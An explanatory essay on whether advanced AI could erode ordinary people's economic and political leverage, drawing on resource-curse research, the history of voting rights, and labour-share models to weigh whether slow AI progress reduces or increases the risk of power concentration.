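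Some employees want their companies to stop training new models. This would limit the danger of misuse without widening the gap between insiders and everyone else. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, Grande (2026) reports that on November 30 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models. What a company pauses strongly affects the distribution of power. If it delays a release but its staff keep using the model, their lead over everyone else grows as the delay continues.

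## Do governments neglect people whose taxes and work they do not need?

Governments that live on oil money can do without most of their citizens' taxes and work, so their record is the closest available evidence of what might happen if AI funded the state. Since about 1980, oil money has helped dictators stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Oil-rich rulers don't always neglect people materially, and some give their citizens a great deal of money but almost no say in government.

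### How oil money can hold back democracy

A government with enough oil money can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may care less about how it spends the money. It can also buy support with public jobs and subsidies, stop independent groups from forming, and pay for a bigger army and police force. Ross (2001) tested these explanations in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997.

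The idea about taxes comes from the history of England and France, where rulers who needed money had to bargain with people who could refuse it. It may not apply everywhere. Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and found that countries that relied on oil exports scored lower five years later than their income, religion and earlier score would predict. He calculates that a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 loses about 1.5 points because of it. The predicted loss is larger in poorer countries. When a country of 20 million people starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year, it is predicted to lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800, and 0.16 if it was $8,000.

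Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the leverage argument, because farming needs many workers and its profits go mainly to private individuals, while an oil field employs few people and its revenue often goes directly to the state. An AI company with a small staff would be more like an oil field than a farm.

The evidence for particular explanations of the link between oil and weaker democracy is less strong. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Accounting for government spending reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%, so most of the link remains unexplained. The tax effect also disappeared when Ross looked two or three years after a change in taxes instead of one, which fits poorly with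 the theory that paying taxes leads citizens to expect a say in government.

### Comparing oil states with themselves

Saudi Arabia might be undemocratic for reasons older than its oil industry. Ross's result was vulnerable to this objection, since oil no longer had a clear effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times.

To address the problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), following countries from as early as 1800 up to 2006. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found eight where democracy tended to decline as resource income rose, 19 where democracy and resource income rose together, and 26 with no clear pattern. A statistical analysis of 163 countries also found no sign that oil harmed democracy.

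Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, used the same data to reply to Haber and Menaldo. They object that Haber and Menaldo judged the oil states by whether they had become more democratic, when most of the world was becoming more democratic too. The oil states moved toward democracy much less than the rest. Andersen and Ross also argue that the long time span hides a change around 1980. The table gives the chance that a country became a democracy in a given year, by oil production per person.

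| Period | Less than $100 of oil | At least $100 | At least $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later yearly rates, about 56% of dictatorships with little oil would become democracies over 22 years, compared with 29% of those that produced at least $100 of oil per person.

Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments took control of the profits. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies dominated the industry and kept much of the money. Governments then renegotiated contracts or nationalised the companies' assets. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit that they can't prove this caused the change. Dictatorships without oil were also under unusual pressure in the 1980s and 1990s, so oil may have mattered more in those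 years because it helped dictatorships resist that pressure.

By their estimate, oil income explains only about 4.5% of the changes in democracy scores among oil-rich dictatorships after 1984, so a dictator's oil revenue does little to predict when he will fall.

Later work mostly supports them. The political scientist Lall filled in missing data with statistical estimates and also found that oil held back democracy only after governments took over the industry. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) found that 33 of 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine percentage points relative to other countries. This is better evidence than a comparison between Norway and Saudi Arabia, because it follows the same countries as their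 revenue fell.

Nearly all of this evidence is about dictatorships, however. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) describes the political harm of oil as making authoritarian governments last longer. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found oil had no average effect on countries that were already democratic. The evidence therefore gives more support to the fear that AI revenue would keep existing autocrats in power than to the fear that it would end democracy in the United States.

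### Norway, the Gulf and Equatorial Guinea

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that oil supplies roughly 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. The figure for Norway is about right. The Norwegian Government's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts its net cash flow from petroleum at about 664 billion kroner in 2025. According to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*, other taxes came to just over 40% of the mainland economy's output, which excludes the oil industry. If that output was a little over 4 trillion kroner, petroleum supplied about 28% of the combined revenue from the two sources.

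Her figure for the Gulf is now too high for Saudi Arabia, its largest country. Oil brought in 55% of the Saudi government's revenue in 2025, according to finance ministry figures in TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia's 2025 budget deficit rises to $73bn*. That is also well below the 75% that Drago and Laine give. Equatorial Guinea's finances are harder to check. An international body that promotes openness about oil and mining revenue dropped the country in 2010 after it missed a deadline to prove it met the rules.

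Saudi Arabia has reduced its reliance on oil partly by taxing its people more. It introduced a sales tax of 5% in 2018 and raised it to 15% in 2020, but Saudis still can't elect a national parliament. This is consistent with Waterbury's doubts that taxes lead people to demand a say in government. If taxes do have this effect, it may take longer than a few years, or happen only where people are free to organise.

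One of two common explanations for why Norway escaped the resource curse is that it had strong democratic institutions before it had oil. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, more than fifty years before anyone found a large oil field off the coast. Equatorial Guinea and Saudi Arabia also fit this explanation, because neither was a democracy before it had oil. Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, and the country became a major oil producer only in the 1990s. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when oil was found there.

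The other explanation is that Norway never became dependent enough on oil. Its government still taxes people heavily and needs most of them to work. It also saves much of the oil money in a fund that invests abroad. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025) puts the fund at about 19.8 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, or roughly 3.5 million kroner for each resident. ArcticToday's *Norway raises oil gas revenue forecast to 78 billion for 2026* (2026) reports that the government planned to spend 579 billion kroner from the fund in 2026, less than it expected to receive from petroleum.

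Other countries' histories suggest that dependence on resources doesn't by itself determine whether a country stays democratic. Botswana was the most mineral-reliant country in Ross's 1995 figures, with mineral exports worth 35% of its output, but it has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, and its voters removed the governing party in 2024. The tiny Pacific state of Nauru remained a democracy even though it lived almost entirely on phosphate and charged no income tax. Early institutions don't guarantee that democracy will last, either. Venezuela had been a democracy for forty years when voters elected Hugo Chávez, who then dismantled the checks on his power with the help of an oil boom. In 1995, its oil exports were worth 19% of its output, not far above Norway's 13%.

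Institutions therefore seem to affect whether governments neglect their people more than the share of revenue from natural resources does, at least up to Norway's share. But no large, rich democracy has ever drawn almost all its revenue from natural resources. Hadshar expects all government revenue to come from AI eventually, which would be a far greater dependence on one source than Norway's institutions have had to withstand.

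### Who gets looked after in an oil state

The Gulf states also challenge a simple version of the leverage argument, in which rulers look after the people they need. Their economies depend on millions of migrant workers, who build the cities and staff the hospitals. Hadshar notes that these workers have very limited rights. Employers can often have them sent home and replace them with other migrants, so the workers have little leverage even though the state needs their work.

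Citizens get public jobs, free health care and cheap fuel, even though the state needs their work less. Rulers still have reasons to keep them content, including the risk of revolt. In early 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the Saudi king, who didn't need his subjects' taxes, announced about $130 billion of new spending on wages, housing and benefits.

Oil can make people richer without giving them more say in government. In Kuwait and Qatar, merchants once had influence because rulers depended on them for revenue. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made these governments less accountable to the merchants. However, Kuwait kept the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf despite relying heavily on oil, until its emir suspended it in 2024.

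Oil gave Equatorial Guinea a high average income, but most people stayed poor. Hadshar describes the ruling family as treating the state like its personal wealth, and French courts convicted the president's son of embezzling public money. Comparing the country with the Gulf states suggests that rulers who don't need people's work may still pay for their loyalty, but can choose not to if they feel safe enough. A government with robot police might feel safer than any oil monarchy has.

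### How ordinary people won the vote

Rulers often gave people the vote when refusing it looked dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites did so to prevent revolution. Temporary handouts would not have been enough, because a government could withdraw them once the unrest ended, while the vote gave people a lasting way to defend what they had won.

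In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that, from 1820 to 1938, European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events elsewhere in Europe. Foreign unrest is a useful measure of the threat of revolution because a country's own voting reforms are unlikely to have caused it. In Britain, Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the farm workers' riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform, who widened the vote in 1832.

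Strikes sometimes worked the same way. In 1893, Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within days parliament gave it to all adult men, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. Workers struck again in 1902 to end these extra votes, but soldiers fired on protesters and the strike failed. The country needed its workers as much as in 1893, so being needed wasn't enough. Workers also had to persuade the government that giving way would harm it less than using force.

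Strikes can still limit how employers use machines. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they wanted. The year before, Hollywood writers struck for almost five months and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. Both groups could win these limits because their employers couldn't yet manage without them.

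Other voting reforms had less to do with threats. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a campaign of meetings and petitions, without a general strike or a revolt. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many members of the British elite wanted more voters because politicians could win a small electorate with personal favours but had to offer a large one useful public services such as clean water. If they are right, people can gain political rights because the powerful disagree among themselves, even when nobody threatens to withhold anything.

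### What mass armies changed

Mass conscription led governments to tax the rich much more heavily. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that countries that fought the world wars with mass armies raised their top tax rates far more than countries that stayed out. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% before the First World War to 77% in 1918. Giving poor people the vote made much less difference by itself, which is another reason to doubt the simple theory that a poor majority will vote for high taxes.

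Scheve and Stasavage explain this mainly as a matter of fairness. When a government forced ordinary men to risk their lives, people could argue that the rich should at least pay for the war, especially if they were profiting from it. This argument became weaker once armies relied more on advanced weapons and less on large numbers of soldiers. AI would take this change further, so governments might have no reason to raise taxes on the rich in a future war.

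The need for soldiers is less closely linked to the vote. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, partly because it was hard to deny it to those who had fought. But the same law excluded women under 30, including many who had worked in munitions factories, and Prussia had conscripted men for most of the nineteenth century without giving them equal votes. Military service gave people a strong claim to the vote, but rulers could ignore it until a defeat, a revolt or a rival party made that dangerous.

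Governments have also given people benefits to avoid giving them power. Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, while his government was banning socialist organisations. German men could vote for the national parliament, but the emperor chose the chancellor. Bismarck wanted workers to feel they depended on the state. A government funded by AI could use a universal income for the same purpose.

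### Why retired people keep their votes

Qureshi's objection about retired people is strong, because they keep their votes and often do better than younger people who need help. Since 2011, British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, but they froze most benefits for people of working age between 2016 and 2020. If leverage from work mattered most, we might expect the opposite, because an unemployed person could soon be working again and a pensioner probably won't be.

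A better explanation is that older people are more likely to vote, and politicians who cut pensions can expect to lose their support. This is good evidence that people without economic leverage can protect their interests where elections still decide who governs.

The best reply is that retired people live among workers the state still depends on, who could strike to protect their parents' pensions and their own. Many voters also think pensioners have earned their money, but are often less generous towards people who they think could work but don't. In 1996, the United States set a five-year lifetime limit on federally funded cash welfare for most families and required many recipients to work.

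This reply explains why pensions are popular, but it doesn't show that votes would become useless if hardly anyone worked. In that society, nearly all voters would depend on state payments, so a party that cut them would offend almost everyone. Votes might protect people's incomes very well, but they would do less to protect elections, because a leader who cancelled one would no longer face a general strike.

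The head of an AI company who took over the world might give everyone the vote because he believed in it, but Hadshar doesn't want people's rights to depend on a ruler's values.

### How AI companies differ from oil fields

AI is harder to tax than oil because an AI company can move its headquarters, its profits and copies of its models abroad, while an oil field stays where it is. The ability to leave also gives the company's owners more influence over governments that want it to stay. Data centres are harder to move than software once they are built and connected to a power supply, so they are more like oil fields.

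Who gets the profits matters more for the comparison with the resource curse. Oil began to hold back democracy only when governments took the profits. If AI companies kept most of theirs, they would be more like the foreign oil companies of the 1950s, and the danger would be powerful companies more than a rich, unaccountable state. If governments taxed the companies heavily or nationalised them, those governments would be more like the oil states of the 1980s. A democracy can take most of the profits without losing control of its leaders, as Norway does by taxing oil companies' profits at 78% and owning two-thirds of the largest one, Equinor. But a government that had already escaped the control of parliament and the courts might use the money as the oil monarchies have.

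AI companies also depend on customers, whereas an oil ministry depends little on its citizens because the state can sell all its oil abroad. Much of the AI industry's income comes from firms that employ people and sell to people. Customers can move to a rival, and workers who lose their wages buy less. The protection this gives people would weaken if AI companies sold mainly to each other, to governments, or to people spending state payments funded by taxes on the same companies.

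Many shareholders own parts of the largest AI companies, but that doesn't always give them control. Suppose a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of his shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. He has 100 of the 190 votes, so the other shareholders can't outvote him even if they all agree. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through this kind of arrangement.

Rich democracies also start out depending on their citizens much more than the Gulf states do. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue, according to Dorrell. If a general strike stopped a tenth of those payments, the American government would lose 6.7% of its revenue. If AI supplied nearly all revenue and employment taxes only 10%, the same strike would cost the government 1%.

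Most countries don't have a leading AI company to tax. They may face the opposite problem from an oil state, losing income tax as foreign AI replaces their workers and the profits go to the United States or China. Their governments would still need taxes from their citizens, who would have less money to pay them.

### Remedies that restore income

Sending people money is the most direct answer to lost wages, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed some form of universal basic income. Hadshar and others have objected that it gives people nothing they could withhold from a government, as they can now withhold work or taxes.

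Alaska shows how much such a payment depends on politics. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and it has charged no personal income tax for decades. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But when the oil price fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans could still vote him out, but people who had lost that power would have had few ways to respond.

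The money could come from taxing AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in May 2025, even though he said this was against his own economic interest. It could also come from higher taxes on capital gains, but a reader who had researched tax policy for AI pointed out under Dorrell's article that people pay these taxes only when they sell assets, and that the rich can borrow against their shares instead. Companies can also move profits to countries with low taxes. A tax on computing power might be harder to avoid because officials can see where a data centre is, but companies could build new ones elsewhere unless several countries agreed on similar rates.

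A public wealth fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay for public services long after the first tax windfall, but much depends on who controls it. Norway's parliament sets the rules for spending from its fund, while the crown prince chairs Saudi Arabia's. If the public has already lost control of the government, a large fund doesn't give people any leverage over their rulers, who gain another source of income that doesn't depend on taxpayers.

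### Remedies that preserve leverage

Taxing workers and machines more equally could help people keep their jobs, and with them the power to strike. The economist Daron Acemoglu says that taxes add about 25% to the cost of employing someone in the United States but only about 5% to the cost of software and equipment. At those rates, an employee who costs $50,000 before tax would cost $62,500 after tax, while an AI system that does the same work for $55,000 before tax would cost $57,750. The employer would then have a reason to replace the employee, who would be cheaper than the AI system if both were taxed at the same rate.

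Taxes on AI that replaces workers can delay job losses while people and machines cost about the same, but they would do little once AI became very cheap. If an AI system cost $10,000, as in Drago and Laine's example, a government would have to tax it at 525% to make it as expensive as the employee it replaced. In 2017, Bill Gates proposed taxing robots that replace workers, but officials would struggle to decide what counts as a robot and whether a company had dismissed someone because of one.

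Davidson's proposal to give everyone capital would give people more leverage if it included shares in AI companies with real voting power. A pension fund that held a tenth of a company could oppose a director or demand to know whom the company's AI systems obeyed, which someone who only receives a monthly payment cannot do. Governments could require AI companies to give every share equal votes, or give citizens shares that they could not sell for some years, so that poorer people who needed money would not immediately sell them to the rich.

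| Remedy | Does it replace lost income? | What could people withhold? | How could they lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Yes | Nothing new | A budget cut |
| Equal taxes on workers and machines | Only by saving jobs | Their work | AI becomes much cheaper |
| Public wealth fund | Yes, if it pays for services or dividends | Nothing new | Leaders take control of the fund |
| Shares with equal votes | Yes, if the companies pay dividends | Their votes and support for directors | Owners sell, or the state confiscates the shares |

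Shareholders would still have less leverage than workers do now. Workers can start a strike in a day without anyone's permission, while shareholders have to wait for a vote, win it, and rely on a court to enforce the result. Scattered owners also rarely act together, and the managers of large investment funds usually vote on their behalf. So a government that wanted people to keep some leverage would do better to spread ownership while courts are still independent and most people still have jobs. Workers could then strike if the government tried to take the shares back.

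## Does slow AI progress reduce the danger or add to it?

Slow AI progress would leave time to spread ownership, which takes years, while people can still strike. It would also give inequality and democratic backsliding more time to worsen before the most capable systems arrive. Whether the extra time helps depends largely on what happens to people's work, which is hard to judge from wages alone.

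### Wages, the labour share and leverage

People can lose leverage without taking a pay cut. Suppose a country's output doubles while the labour share halves.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 140 |

Workers can buy as much as before, but the income of capital owners has risen from two-thirds of the workers' total income to more than twice that total. The owners can now outbid workers for anything in limited supply, such as city land, newspapers or a politician's time.

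How much a general strike would cost the owners, which the table doesn't show, depends on whether the machines still need people to run them. If they do, a strike halts all production and costs the owners 140, where it would once have cost them 40. Workers then have more leverage than before, even though the labour share has halved. If the machines can instead produce 140 by themselves and workers add 60 on top, workers earn the same wages, but a strike costs the owners nothing because the 60 they lose in output equals the 60 they save in wages.

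The labour share measures how a country divides its income, while people's leverage depends on whether production can continue without them. Economists have much better data on the labour share than on leverage.

### When the labour share falls

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as made up of small tasks, some much harder to automate than others. Automating more tasks raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. As long as production still needs some human work, investment in more machines makes that work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on how quickly capital builds up compared with how quickly tasks are automated.

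With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, and while human work is still scarce, output is

Y = 0.5 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L),

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour, which stays at 1. The labour share is the second term in the brackets divided by the sum of both. The first row below uses their starting values, and the other two show what happens if machines learn to do 80% of tasks.

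| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 66% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 22% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 20 | 6.9 | 56% | 3.9 |

Slow progress looks much better for workers in this model because it gives investors time to build more capital. Wages fall by more than half if automation comes too quickly for anyone to build more machines, but the same automation nearly triples wages if investors have time to build about four times as much capital.

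Wages keep pace with output only if the tasks that only people can do disappear slowly enough. With Korinek and Suh's values, that means by less than 9% a year. Above 18%, wages collapse and the labour share heads towards zero. In between, wages rise forever but more slowly than output, so the labour share dwindles even as workers get richer. At 12% a year, for example, wages would eventually grow by 12% a year and output by 18%. (Korinek and Suh write that the labour share tends to one in this range, but their growth rates imply that it tends to zero.) The percentages come from an illustrative simulation, so the pattern matters more than the exact thresholds.

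Their four scenarios show how much the outcome depends on pace.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Human-only tasks shrink by 1% a year | They grow by about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| AI can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AI can do everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
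| A burst of automation, then slow progress | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a shorter account of the same scenarios, stresses that wages may fall even if AI never learns to do everything.

Slow automation may only postpone the collapse in wages if the economy also depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their model and give it 10% of income, wages in the slowest scenario peak after about ten years. By year 25, labour is no longer scarce and a worker earns no more than a machine.

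In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect full automation to send nearly all income to the owners of capital. They explain that in the past, accumulating capital has made each piece of it less profitable and workers more valuable, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Robots that don't need operators would break this link. But if people remained essential for some important goods and services, demand for their work could soar and labour's share of income might even rise.

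Who had an income would then depend on who owned the robots. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and that about a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned. Many poorer households have much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute little to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

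Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also expects the labour share to fall to zero, but argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI, because if AI made them worse off, they could set up an area without it and carry on as before. Their pay would be limited by the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose this limit keeps total wages at 60 while output grows to 6,000. The labour share would then be 1%, even though wages hadn't fallen.

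Restrepo's economy resembles the one in which the owners lose nothing from a strike, because machines and people add to output separately. He points out that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but in the future he describes, nobody would miss us. Wages could therefore rise even as workers lose all their economic leverage.

### Objections to a vanishing labour share

Restrepo's reassurance about wages may be less secure than his prediction about the labour share. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that minerals and other scarce inputs might still limit growth. Restrepo accepts that people in an area without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for such inputs. Thompson et al. also question Restrepo's assumption that employers pay workers what their work adds to output. If the owners of AI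 companies gained overwhelming political power, they might change the rules so that workers got less.

Thompson and colleagues expect the transition to be slow in any case. Chips are improving more slowly than they once did, and automating a task is often technically possible long before it is cheaper than paying someone to do it. They cite research that found that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

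Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the labour share could fall a long way but thinks zero is an extreme case. Either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or investors would have to find it worthwhile to keep adding capital forever. He doubts that investors would, because rapid progress quickly makes equipment obsolete.

Suppose an investor wants a 4% return on a $100,000 robot. If better robots halve its value within a year, it has to earn $54,000 that year to be worth buying. If it loses only 10% of its value, it has to earn $14,000. Slow progress therefore removes an obstacle to accumulating robots. Having more robots would help workers as long as the robots needed people, for the reason Korinek and Suh give. Once the robots didn't need people, having more of them would mostly enrich their owners.

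If labour's share of income fell to 30%, most people would still earn wages and pay taxes. But that share could be low enough to give a few owners of capital great political influence, so whether it eventually reaches zero matters less for the distribution of power than for economic theory.

### What has happened to work so far

The American labour share has fallen, but AI can't explain most of the decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But much of the fall since 2000 happened before 2015, well before companies had chatbots. Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn’t over* describes a five-point drop in labour's true share as a somewhat conservative estimate. With $30 trillion of income in the economy, that is about $10,000 a year for each worker.

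The evidence about young people is more direct. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare the jobs AI could affect most with jobs it could affect less. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed jobs relative to the others, while older workers in the same jobs had seen no similar decline. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers.

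Remote work is one alternative explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also ones people can do from home, where beginners may learn less. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company before and after its offices closed in the pandemic. Before the closure, engineers who sat in the same building as their whole team received 22% more feedback on their code than those who didn't. Most of this advantage disappeared when everyone went home. If beginners are harder to train remotely, companies have less reason to hire them, with or without AI. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when they excluded jobs that people could do remotely, which suggests that remote work is not the whole explanation. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring after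 the pandemic may also have contributed.

Even if AI accounts for the whole gap, it has not yet taken away most workers' leverage. But it may have started to block the usual way of gaining that leverage, because a 22-year-old who can't get a first job never becomes an experienced employee whom a company would struggle to replace. This loss would take years to show up in economy-wide figures.

We know less about whether losing work to AI would turn people against democracy. Dorrell notes that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis. But governments were also cutting spending, so we can't attribute the fall in trust to unemployment alone.

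Experiments can separate the fear of automation from everything else that happens in a slump. In three survey experiments, reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs but didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang measured support for policies, not trust in democracy, and reading about job losses is very different from losing a job. Still, her results suggest that warnings alone may not get people to demand protection in advance. Carvalho cites a similar reason for doubt from a 2023 Pew survey, in which 62% of people expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major effect on their own job.

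### How slow progress could weaken a society

In one possible scenario, a democracy has twenty years before AI can do nearly everything. In the early years, companies hire fewer beginners and replace only some of the staff who leave. Unemployment rises only slightly, but many office workers can no longer bargain for higher pay. Layoffs in any one year are too few to start a mass movement, and people who still have good jobs see little reason to join one.

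The money that companies save goes mostly to their owners, and the richest people invest in AI companies that ordinary savers can't yet buy into. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025, so a growing part of these gains may be out of most people's reach. The gap in returns between the richest people and ordinary savers matters far more if it lasts twenty years than if it lasts three.

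Some of the new wealth then goes into politics. The 2026 American midterms showed that voters can defeat a well-funded campaign on an issue they care about, but they can't follow every tax clause and procurement rule for two decades. Carvalho suggests that governments desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind other countries may give AI companies separate, more lenient laws. This would help the companies buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics. The companies could also put pressure on a whole country by refusing to serve it, much as workers do by striking.

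Resentment grows in the places that have lost most, and a candidate who promises to take on the elite wins an election. As in the cases Rau and Stokes studied, he may weaken the courts whether or not he does anything about inequality. He may also make a deal with the companies he campaigned against, since they can supply AI to help him govern and he can protect them from regulation. Meanwhile, judges and journalists use whatever AI assistants they can afford or are allowed to have. By the time AI can replace officials and soldiers, the people who might object have less money, weaker courts and worse information than they had at the start.

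Each step has some evidence behind it, but the whole chain is much less certain than any one step. If there were five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be 17%. However, the danger doesn't depend on every step happening. A country with extreme inequality and captured courts is easier to take over even if everyone in it has an excellent AI assistant.

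Slow AI progress also gives leaders' values time to change. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi worried that commitment to people who no longer work might fade over a generation, a concern she traced to the policy writer Anton Leicht.

Hadshar shares this concern but questions how strong the commitment is now, given how little rich countries spend on aid. She also expects power grabs to put worse people in power, if those who seek power most eagerly tend to lack empathy. On the other hand, values don't always fade as material interests change, and today's widespread belief in equal political rights took several generations to develop. Leicht's worry therefore seems most serious where children grow up without ever seeing ordinary people refuse the powerful anything. Regular elections that sometimes remove the government would still let children see this, even if few people worked.

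A very slow change can still concentrate power. Hadshar points out that farming allowed people to accumulate wealth and pass it on, which created much more hierarchical societies than those of hunter-gatherers. This took thousands of years and nobody planned it. But the example is weak evidence about modern democracies, which can notice such a change and pass laws about it.

### Why more time could help

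Slow progress reduces the advantage of being ahead. Recently, the length of tasks AI can do has doubled every four months, so a developer six months ahead of its rivals has AI that can do tasks about 2.8 times as long as theirs can. If that length doubled every two years instead, the same lead would let its AI do tasks only 19% longer. Slow progress also makes it much harder to imagine the scenario Hadshar considers most dependent on an intelligence explosion, in which a company secretly builds a robot army and takes over the world.

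Slow progress would also give countries more chances to correct mistakes. Over twenty years, Americans would elect five presidents and ten Congresses, whereas over three years they might elect only one president and one or two Congresses. Courts could hear several rounds of cases about how governments use AI. A bad early law would do less harm because legislators would have time to replace it, and countries could learn from each other's failures.

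If manual workers did gain leverage for a while, Hadshar expects many other people would move into manual jobs, which would limit how much any one group gained. If AI put thousands of a city's accountants out of work and many retrained as electricians, the shortage of electricians would eventually end, and electricians would lose their strong bargaining position. But a country that relied on manual work would still come to a halt if its manual workers went on strike together.

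Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she would not be very worried if AI stopped improving at the level it had reached at the time. She would then expect only moderate concentration of power, of a kind familiar from history. She also thinks human institutions could respond in time if change continued at today's pace, though she doesn't find it plausible that it will. Even without an intelligence explosion, she expects technology to change much faster than it does now and to make events harder to follow.

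Hadshar's view suggests that the worst case is a middling speed of AI progress. People's work might then lose its value within a working lifetime, too quickly for laws to adjust but slowly enough for wealth and influence to build up. Institutions can keep up with very slow progress, while very fast progress makes a power grab easier but leaves society little time to deteriorate beforehand. She also thinks that control over what people believe matters more in slower scenarios, because such control takes time to turn into power.

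### What waiting does to a democracy's chances

A simple calculation shows why the effect of delay depends on a country's condition. Suppose, in line with Rau and Stokes's figures, that each year a healthy democracy has a 1 in 84 chance of starting to backslide and a backsliding one has a 1 in 9 chance of stopping. The table gives the chance that a country is backsliding when AI becomes able to replace officials and soldiers. The last column assumes that inequality and money in politics make backsliding episodes start twice as often and last twice as long.

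| Country's condition now | AI arrives in 3 years | In 20 years, same risks | In 20 years, worse conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy democracy | 3% | 9% | 24% |
| Already backsliding | 71% | 16% | 43% |

Slow AI progress adds to the danger in a healthy democracy, which starts with nothing wrong and has more time to develop problems. It greatly reduces the danger in a country that is already backsliding, because that country will probably have replaced its leader by the time the technology arrives. Worse conditions cancel about half of that benefit, but the country is still better off than if the technology had arrived while the leader was at his strongest.

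The calculation counts every episode that ends as a recovery, although some end in dictatorship, which makes delay look better than it is. It also assumes that all countries face the average risk and leaves out that one episode makes another more likely. But it shows that delay is neither good nor bad in general. For the United States, which most experts think has become less democratic since 2024, it gives some reason to prefer a delay that includes several competitive elections.

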